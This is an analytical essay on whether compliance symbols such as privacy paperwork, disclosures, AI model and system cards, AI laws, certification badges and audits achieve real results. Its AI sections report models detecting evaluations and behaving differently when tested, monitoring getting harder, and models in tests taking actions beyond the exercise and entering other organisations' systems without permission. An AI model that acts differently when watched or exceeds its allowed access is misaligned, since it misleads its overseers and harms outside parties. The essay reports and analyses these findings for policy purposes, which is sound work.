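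Courts can also make it a legal rule to accept the symbol in place of the result. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had tried to deal with harassment and the employee had not used the employer's grievance procedure. Legislators can do something similar in advance through a presumption of compliance, an issue that also arises with the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content.

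### Privacy offices and their paperwork

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the law professor Ari Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way. The GDPR requires "privacy by design" without defining it precisely, and FTC settlements demand "adequate" notice. Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff about how firms interpret such terms. The staff knew that "risk" in the GDPR refers to risks to the people whose data a firm holds, yet several described programmes that dealt mainly with risks to the firm, such as fines and bad publicity.

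Eleven of 13 compliance professionals agreed with an executive who said the firm documented everything to have a log "when someone comes after us". A former Google employee remembered a manager reporting that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". These recollections come from a small group and are better evidence of how people saw the reviews than of how much data the firms collected.

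Waldman's best documentary evidence concerns Google, which had to submit an outside assessment of its privacy programme to the FTC roughly every two years under a 2011 order. An assessment is weaker than an audit because the assessor can rely on what managers assert. The first report concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks and that its controls were effective. In the redacted version that Waldman read, the report supported both conclusions with Google's own description of its programme. The redactions may have hidden independent testing, but an outsider could not tell.

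Waldman accepts that many firms take their privacy structures seriously and that many privacy officers work hard for users. But he told TeachPrivacy in an interview that "the very approach is flawed", because firms co-opt even people who care about privacy. According to the review site Jotwell, his later book, based on nearly four years of research, similarly found that firms repurposed their privacy staff's work to serve data collection.

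### When disclosure frees the discloser

A disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar. Advisers who had a better look at the jar gave them suggestions, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose that conflict of interest, they suggested even higher values. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the bias.

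One explanation is that advisers felt a warning fulfilled their duty. Another is that they expected the guessers to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate. Either way, the disclosure was accurate but left the people it was meant to protect worse off. The experiment involved strangers and a jar of coins, so it is weaker evidence about professionals with clients and a reputation to keep.

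### Why legislators like symbols

Murray Edelman, a political scientist, argued in 1964 that laws often reassure the public while leaving the benefits with organised interests. Most voters stop paying attention once a law has passed, while the regulated industry keeps watching and tries to influence how officials apply it. A mark suits this pattern because voters can see it for themselves.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have argued that legislators turn to mandatory disclosure because it costs the treasury almost nothing and meets less resistance from industry than a ban would. Supporters of free markets and of consumer protection can both vote for it. These reasons explain why disclosure laws are common, but they don't show that any of these laws was passed in place of a stronger measure.

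Legislators can also borrow firms' own symbols. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman counted more than fifty proposals for comprehensive American privacy laws in three years. Most combined individual rights with internal compliance, the kind of structure his interviewees described as a log for the firm's protection.

The economist Richard Thaler, a leading advocate of nudges (mild measures that steer people without forbidding anything), observed in 2017 that nobody had shown nudges displacing stronger policies. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether they do in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, using six experiments in which participants made hypothetical policy decisions. In the first, some participants could only adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton or do nothing, while others could also adopt a nudge that enrolled households in renewable energy unless they opted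 out. In later experiments, some people decided on the nudge before they reached the tax. Two experiments also paired a rise in the tax that funds American state pensions with a nudge to save for retirement.

| Experiment | Support for the tax, alone or first | Support with the nudge on offer, or first | Fall clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 2, tax described mildly | 72% | 63% | No |
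| 2, costs of the tax stressed | 46% | 38% | No |
| 3, costs stressed | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| 4, carbon tax | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 4, pension tax | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 5, policy school alumni, carbon tax | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 5, policy school alumni, pension tax | 64% | 54% | No |
| 6 | 70% | 60% | No |

All nine comparisons show a fall, although four of the falls could individually be due to chance. The third experiment also paired the carbon tax with the retirement nudge, and support for the tax stayed at 44%, so people were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Putting the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

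Participants seem to have thought the nudge would work. In the first experiment they rated it about as effective as the tax. The alumni, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy, rated it slightly higher.

The last experiment tested whether more information would restore support for the tax. When people learned that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of people who saw the nudge first without that information. Telling people that the revenue could reduce other taxes raised support to 73%. About 80% still supported the nudge in each case, so learning that its effect was small did not reduce support for it.

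The experiments by Hagmann and colleagues used survey answers about hypothetical choices, and the report on food labels in supermarkets showed how much such effects can shrink in real life. Legislatures also have to contend with budgets and lobbyists. The nudge in the experiments was a default, and voters might expect a mark to achieve less. Hagmann and colleagues identified a way political substitution can happen, but their experiments cannot show how many laws it has prevented.

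### The case for letting firms work it out

Someone inside the firm has to decide what a vague duty requires, and there is evidence that some people do this well. Waldman cites Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who described how nine leading privacy professionals at multinational companies filled the gaps in the law. In their account, pressure from the FTC, campaigners, the market and the press moved American privacy practice beyond notices and consent forms, towards the more substantive aim of not violating consumers' expectations. A detailed rule from the 1990s could hardly have protected those expectations on smartphones, which did not yet exist in their current form.

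Fear of punishment can also help. A possible fine of 4% of worldwide revenue can make executives listen to a privacy officer when they would otherwise see privacy as an obstacle to profit. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), the privacy lawyer Al Gidari disputed Waldman's conclusion, saying it was false to infer that assessments were not working.

The two accounts partly describe different people. Leading privacy officers probably work at firms that give them influence, whereas Waldman also spoke to engineers whose own work had been reviewed. In *Privacy Law in Practice*, Gulati-Gilbert finds reason for both optimism and alarm in the existing interviews, which show a growing community of knowledgeable professionals held back by how their organisations work.

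Interviews cannot settle the disagreement, because neither side measured what happened to users' data. The app tests described earlier did, but they did not record which developers had a privacy office. A study that combined interviews with app tests could show whether firms with stronger privacy offices send less undeclared data.

Trans fat is the best political counterexample, because a label preceded a ban and probably made it easier. The experiments on nudges do not contradict this, since their participants decided on both policies within minutes, while the label had years to work. A mild measure can build support for a stronger one if it produces evidence that the stronger one is affordable, but is more likely to displace it if people believe the problem is already solved.

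### Signs that a symbol has taken over

An outsider should look first for a count of the result the law was meant to produce. Hiring goals worked because somebody could compare them with the payroll. For a website, the equivalent is the number of trackers that load after a visitor refuses them. A firm that publishes how many employees completed privacy training, but not how much data it collects, gives outsiders no way to judge whether the training helped.

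It also matters who produced the evidence. An assessor who runs the product or reads its logs may find something that contradicts the firm, but one who only reads the firm's answers to a questionnaire is unlikely to, as Google's report suggests.

A structure with real authority also sometimes forces the firm to give something up, so a privacy office should be able to name products it delayed or features it removed. A perfect approval record is ambiguous, because engineers who expect a refusal may fix problems before the review. A regulator can demand the early designs and the released product, and comparing them would show whether engineers made such fixes or the office simply approved whatever it received.

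When a firm uses a rule or procedure, and how consistently, is also good evidence of whether it affected the firm's decisions. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a woman who was refused a promotion sued for sex discrimination, and the firm cited its rule against employing relatives, since her husband worked there too. The court found that the firm had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there, and had not mentioned it to her until she complained. Similarly, an impact assessment that a firm completes after it has fixed a product's design cannot have influenced the design.

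Readers assessing a law can check whether it came with a forecast of its effect. Suppose a minister introduces an energy label, predicts that it will cut electricity use by 2%, and commits to proposing a cap if it falls short. If it does, opponents of the cap will find it hard to argue that the label was enough. A minister who gives no figure leaves voters free to assume, as participants in the carbon tax experiments did, that a mild measure will do as much as a strong one.

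## Model cards and system cards

A model card is a document that describes an AI model, including what it is for, how its developer tested it and where it performs badly. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted developers to use the same headings so that people choosing a model could compare candidates on fairness as well as accuracy. Such a card would be a standardised mark, though closer to a food packet's nutrition table than to a letter grade.

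*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the proposal's nine headings, which cover the model's details, its intended use, factors such as the groups of people it may treat differently, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues filled in example cards for two models, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. They expected a card to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021).

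The main recommendation of "Model Cards for Model Reporting" was that developers report results separately for different groups. Suppose a smile detector correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 photographs, of which 900 show younger adults and 100 show older adults. If it gets 873 of the 900 right, its accuracy is 97% for younger adults but only 77% for older adults. A card that gave only the overall figure of 95% would hide the difference.

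Large developers now publish a longer document, the system card, which covers the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. The distinction matters because one model can be released in several forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

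Anthropic's system cards run to hundreds of pages. Each developer chooses its own headings and tests, so system cards have lost the uniformity that made Mitchell's model cards a standardised mark. A customer would struggle to use them to choose between two companies' models, and most readers are probably researchers, journalists and officials.

### What one card records

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is a typical recent example. Much of the testing follows the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs. These are some of the main results:

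| Area | What Anthropic found | Rating or response |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Capabilities relating to known weapons, but not to novel ones | Same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| AI research | Far from replacing the company's researchers | No sustained doubling of the pace of development |
| Cyberattacks | At least as capable as Mythos 5.1 on every test reported | Temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) |
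| Misalignment (pursuing aims its developer did not intend) | No change in the overall assessment | Low risk of catastrophic harm |
| Work as an agent, without the safeguards used in production | Refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested | Customers get the model with those safeguards added |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests that the company mostly ran itself, and it compares the results mainly with those of Anthropic's earlier models. Outside testing supported the company's finding on AI research. The card lists METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, as one of the outside testers.

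The card also records that, in long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled biological weapons better than its predecessor but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. Including these setbacks makes the card more candid than an advertisement, but Anthropic released the model anyway, so release did not require every result to be good.

Anthropic's thresholds leave more to judgement than the formula behind a refrigerator's energy class. In a test of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, expert teams spent 16 hours using the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, they rated no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons.

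The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, agreed with that conclusion. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold, and called such judgements "a function of vibes". He disagreed with Anthropic about AI research, for which the Opus card uses a doubling of the pace of development as its yardstick. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

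The company can also revise its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. An update can make a threshold stricter or looser, but the company sets the thresholds it has to stay below.

### How complete the cards are

Most AI models come from much smaller developers, who share them on sites such as Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,000 cards there and reported that having a card moderately increased a model's downloads. Developers therefore have some commercial reason to write one.

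Later studies have counted how many models have cards and what the cards include. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about two million models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used software to look for particular fields in the documentation of about 98,000 models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) and *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined much smaller samples, and the second looked only at popular models.

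| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* | About 2 million models | 67% had a card, with a median length of 238 words |
| *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* | About 98,000 models | 39% named datasets, 17% gave technical limitations, 10% had a safety risk assessment |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards | Over 90% described the architecture, about 60% gave uses to avoid |
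| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards | 12 covered intended use, limitations, risks or misuse |

The 10% figure is probably too low. The same software found no model with an entry for intended use, although many popular cards have a section on it. The software may have recognised only certain formats.

Across the studies, developers write more often about what helps people run a model than about what might go wrong. This pattern is more reliable than any one percentage. Of the 18 popular cards, 17 included sample code. These cards were also longer than most, with a median of 1,038 words, which suggests the cards most people see are better than average.

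Large companies have also published these cards late or not at all. In spring 2025 Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score large developers on what they disclose, was lower in 2025 than in 2024.

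### Whether the results hold outside the test

A complete system card can still mislead if the model behaves differently in use than in tests, as with the EU's vacuum cleaner label. Some AI models pose a further problem because they can recognise a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also uses the term to cover any resulting change in the model's behaviour.

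*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without acting on it. In its own audits, Anthropic examined the model's internal states to try to measure whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 were scored as showing this effect, as were 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

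The effect on a card's numbers depends on how far the model's behaviour changes. Let a be the rate of misbehaviour when suspicion guides the model, b the rate when it does not, and q the share of test cases in which it does:

measured rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose two successive models both misbehave in 0.5% of cases when they act on a suspicion that they are being tested and in 10% when they take the situation as real. If the older model acts on its suspicions in 32% of test cases and the newer one in 43%, the measured rates are 7.0% and 5.9%. The card would show an improvement although the newer model behaves no better in either condition. If a model acted on its suspicions in 96% of test cases, the measured rate would be 0.9%.

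These rates are invented, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the real ones. If a equals b, awareness makes no difference. If a model takes more risks because it believes nothing is real, a is larger than b and the test exaggerates the danger. Readers of the card therefore know that the figures may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction.

The EU's ban on refrigerators that detect a test would be hard to apply to AI, because a system that can interpret its surroundings well enough to do useful work will often detect that a test looks artificial. UK AISI has instead built a tool that makes tests look more like real use.

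Developers can also monitor a model after release, usually by having another AI system read its actions and written reasoning, but this is becoming harder too. UK AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than expected.

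UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute made this public on 4 August, eight weeks after the model's system card came out. Because the safeguards were off, the result is weak evidence about the product customers use. But it came from outside the company, and by September Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low after incidents with its models.

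### What the law requires

Several laws now require developers to produce documents like model cards and system cards. The laws differ in whether they also require a process, such as assessing risks before release, or a minimum level of safety for the model.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Unlike a system card, most of this material never becomes public. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

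A voluntary 2025 code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and providers can demonstrate compliance by following it. Under its safety chapter, the provider itself writes down what level of risk it will accept. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report on each new frontier model and notify the state of serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Both laws carry penalties, but neither requires state approval before a model is released. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

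SB 53 requires a firm to follow its own document, which a model card alone does not. This gives the firm a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to weigh the evidence carefully is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to stop at a stated test score.

In Congress, three bills would go further. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Law or bill | What it mainly requires | Who could stop a release |
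|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, plus a risk process for the most capable models | European Commission |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Documents, plus a process the firm designs | No state approval needed, only penalties afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Approval for each advanced model, after independent evaluation | Federal regulator |
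| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A level of safety set by government, with government testers inside companies | Commerce Secretary |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would also let a federal AI agency limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Its main weakness is that most measures would not take effect for 18 months, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months.

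The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

Definitions matter too. An earlier federal draft left out of its list of critical safety incidents those in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which the state laws include, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. (FPF is the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.)

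### Do cards change what developers do?

The best argument for cards is that outsiders read them and object. In June 2026, the first version of the *System Card* for Fable 5 said that limits on requests for help with building frontier AI models "will not be visible to the user". Within an hour of the card appearing on the discussion site Hacker News, a reader quoted the passage. Two days after release, Anthropic changed the description. The safeguard now passed such requests to an Opus model and worked much like the company's other safeguards. The timing suggests that criticism played a part, though Anthropic may have had its own reasons. Without the card, users might have taken much longer to discover the limits.

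Testing can also stop a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, accompanied a decision to keep the model from the public. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that the model would have given attackers ways into nearly all major software. The decision cost Anthropic sales, but the tests and the fear of what attackers might do are enough to explain it. Anthropic used the card to inform the public of a choice it had already made.

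The case against cards draws support from David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years and published his criticisms in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing models and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable.

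OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) notes that the company had delayed a model release over safety concerns, so its staff can sometimes slow a launch. Robinson is one person, and other employees may disagree, but his account resembles the decoupling of written procedures from daily work that Meyer and Rowan described. The reported criticism concerns the pace of launches, so the safety reports could have been accurate and still changed little.

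Campaigners draw a similar conclusion about the law. ARI (2026), short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, joined *Consumer Reports* and other groups in telling Senate leaders that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They want the government to set the standards and independent auditors to check them. (Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under a White House accord, which the next section covers.)

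It is harder to show that documents have displaced stronger rules. In California, the governor vetoed the stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, before SB 53 passed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that after the veto state legislators moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. SB 53 may have been the most that could pass. Stronger rules may be possible in Washington now, where three bills would let the government block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stricter regulation later. If legislators accepted the draft because Anthropic already publishes such detailed cards, that would be political substitution, but the draft alone does not show this.

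A developer could make its card more binding without a new federal law. Before testing a model, it could publish the test result that would stop it from releasing the model, and ask an outside group to run the test. Under SB 53, a developer that put such a limit in its framework and then ignored it would be breaking the law. The developer would still choose the limit, and the limit's usefulness would depend on the quality of the test.

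## Safety badges and certificates for AI

A hospital choosing software to analyse X-rays is unlikely to read a system card of several hundred pages. A badge could spare it the effort if the issuer had checked what the hospital cares about. Most AI badges cover something else, such as how a firm is run or how it handles data.

### What the existing marks attest

The table covers four schemes. The Swiss terms are those of 2023.

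| Scheme | What it attests | Who checks | How long it lasts | If the firm falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE mark on high-risk AI (EU) | The system meets the AI Act's requirements | Usually the provider itself | Until a substantial modification; outside certificates last four or five years at most | Fines, or removal from the market |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The firm has a system for managing AI | A certifier the firm pays | Three years, with yearly visits | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
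| Digital Trust Label (Switzerland) | A digital service meets 35 criteria | Outside auditors, then a committee | Three years, with two audits | The firm must fix faults to get the label |
| AI Verify (Singapore) | Results of tests and process checks | The firm, or a tester it hires | No term, since it produces a report | No penalty |

The AI Act extends the CE mark to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment that postponed the rules to these dates entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The rules were delayed partly because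 the technical standards that firms were supposed to follow were late. The law firm DLA Piper stresses that the Act's assessments, market surveillance and sanctions all remain.

Providers will have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act sets no figure for accuracy. The provider chooses the measure and states the result in the instructions, so a job applicant can't tell from the mark on a hiring tool how often the tool rejects good candidates.

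Providers of most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, will assess their own systems. Biometric systems need assessment by a notified body unless the provider has fully followed EU standards. A large firm that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €400 million, the maximum is €15 million, so if the authorities catch one offender in a hundred, the expected fine is at most €150,000, though losing the right to sell the system could cost more.

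An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to a firm rather than to its products. The standard, published in December 2023, requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a procedure for correcting faults. It does not limit how often a model may err or misbehave, and meeting it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an American assessment firm. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This does not necessarily mean that Schellman made a mistake, because a firm can have a sound procedure for handling incidents and still have incidents. But a customer who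 took the certificate as evidence about Claude's behaviour would have misread it.

The Swiss label was designed for digital services in general. Twelve of its criteria concern security, eight data protection, nine reliability (which includes keeping the service running) and six fair treatment of users. A chatbot could therefore earn the label and still give wrong answers.

The AI label closest to the energy label is a German specification published in 2022 by the engineering association VDE and its partners. It grades an AI product from A to G on transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each of the five gets its own grade, whereas the Nutri-Score combines its components into one. The grades rest largely on a firm's documentation and procedures, because fairness, unlike energy use, has no standard unit of measurement. The specification provides a way to describe products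 but has no inspectors or penalties of its own.

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 and later released its software for anyone to use. AI Verify combines technical tests, such as those for fairness and robustness, with checks on a firm's processes. It sets no pass mark, so a firm can truthfully advertise that it has used AI Verify whatever its results.

### The White House accord

The United States has no official AI badge, but its government has persuaded leading developers to accept outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including the risk of a model hacking other systems. An internal team checks the controls, an independent auditor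 or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees both. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no legal duties and that Trump called it morally binding.

On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

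The deadlines are in an awkward order, because the companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so each company will probably write the criteria its own auditor uses to judge it.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Customers might also take a favourable report on a narrow set of controls as approval of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules favouring accredited firms, but the accord does leave these questions open. The accord has no logo, but developers can use the phrase "independently audited" like a badge when selling their products.

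A shared examiner would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea follows a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers and can fine them or bar them from the trade. An AI body without such powers could at most publish its findings, and only if its members allowed it.

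### Certificates that protect against lawsuits

Another way to get developers to accept outside checks is to offer them legal protection. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a model caused injury or property damage while certified, its developer would have had a defence in court. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year. SB 53, which passed, contains no such protection.

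The state would have given up some of the incentive that liability gives developers to make their models safer. Suppose a developer expects to pay $8 million in damages over a model's life, and a $3 million fix would halve the harm. With full liability, the developer makes the fix because it saves $4 million in damages. If a certificate spares the developer three quarters of the damages, the fix saves only $1 million, so the developer skips it unless the certifier requires it. If several certifiers compete for customers, one that doesn't require the fix will be cheaper to satisfy.

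The case for the bargain is stronger for small firms. A start-up with $1 million in assets can't pay $8 million in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to spend $3 million on a fix. A certifier could require the fix before anybody is hurt. The outcome in both cases depends on how strict the certifier is, and SB 813 relied on the attorney general to choose good certifiers and remove bad ones.

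### How people read AI badges

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), an early study of how the public reacts to AI certification, also examined the Swiss label. It included interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302, a sample that matched the Swiss population by age and sex. Survey participants picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated each from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated both again as if the systems had been awarded it.

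| Average rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

No separate group rated the systems twice without a label, so part of the rise may come from people guessing what the researchers wanted. People still trusted a certified high-stakes system less than an uncertified low-stakes one.

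More worryingly, 71% said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had the label, while only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. Trust also rose for medical diagnosis, although none of the label's four categories measures whether a diagnosis is right. Some interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could produce "blind trust". Only two of the 12 found that "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected, compared with 11 for security.

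Later research is mixed. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports three studies in which a simple certification label increased people's trust in AI and their intention to use it. The paper also found that seeing labelled systems reduced trust in unlabelled ones. This helps buyers if the unlabelled systems are worse, but hurts good developers that cannot afford the label.

However, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found no effect of AI certification labels. It also describes 2020 research suggesting that labels raise trust only up to a point, so a system that already seems trustworthy gains nothing more from one. If so, badges most benefit the developers people trust least, giving them the same incentive that drew dubious websites to TRUSTe's privacy seal.

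The wording of a label can affect how people see an AI system. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" car AI. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly affect how they judged particular driving scenarios, but it made them see the AI as more benevolent, so a badge that a firm earns for encrypting data should probably avoid the word.

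The issuer also matters, though people disagree about who it should be. Interviewees in the Swiss study wanted an auditor with no financial ties to the firm. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found mixed preferences between self-certification and outside certification.

These studies mostly measured trust and stated intentions, which earlier sections showed to be poor guides to the size of real effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar gap in an experiment with 2,610 participants that used warnings instead of badges. Telling people that a chatbot tended to flatter them lowered their trust slightly but had limited effect on whether they followed its advice.

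### Certifying something that keeps changing

A badge for an AI product can go out of date even faster than one for a connected camera. The developer can replace the product's model overnight, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools without the badge changing. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the Swiss label are both valid for three years, far longer than the gap between recent versions of Mythos.

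More frequent tests help, but they can still miss versions of a model. The American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that also arranges insurance for AI agents, now offer a joint service that combines a standard examination of a firm's controls with AIUC's own certificate. Desai reports that the service includes retesting every quarter. If a developer replaces its model every eight weeks and the auditor tests every 13 weeks, the developer will release 13 versions in two years and the auditor will test eight of them, so five will carry the badge untested.

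The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This targets the updates that matter, but the provider is the first to judge which ones qualify. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

General-purpose systems are also hard to certify because a model that summarises contracts safely may give dangerous medical advice. The AI Act ties the CE mark to a system's intended purpose. A company that uses a general chatbot to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. A badge for the model itself would have to cover every purpose or list the ones its auditor examined.

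It takes many tests to show that an AI product rarely fails. If an auditor runs n independent trials and sees no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a chatbot fails in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations therefore takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure, and doing so separately for 20 purposes takes six million. A chatbot that met this standard could still fail nearly 100 times a day if it had 10 million conversations a day.

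This arithmetic assumes that the model behaves in the trials as it does with customers. As described in the section on system cards, recent models often detect signs that they are being tested. Their behaviour may also depend on who is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an August 2026 experiment by the non-profit Transluce that varied the user's identity but kept the tasks the same. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI company staff. An auditor working inside the company may therefore see better behaviour than the public does.

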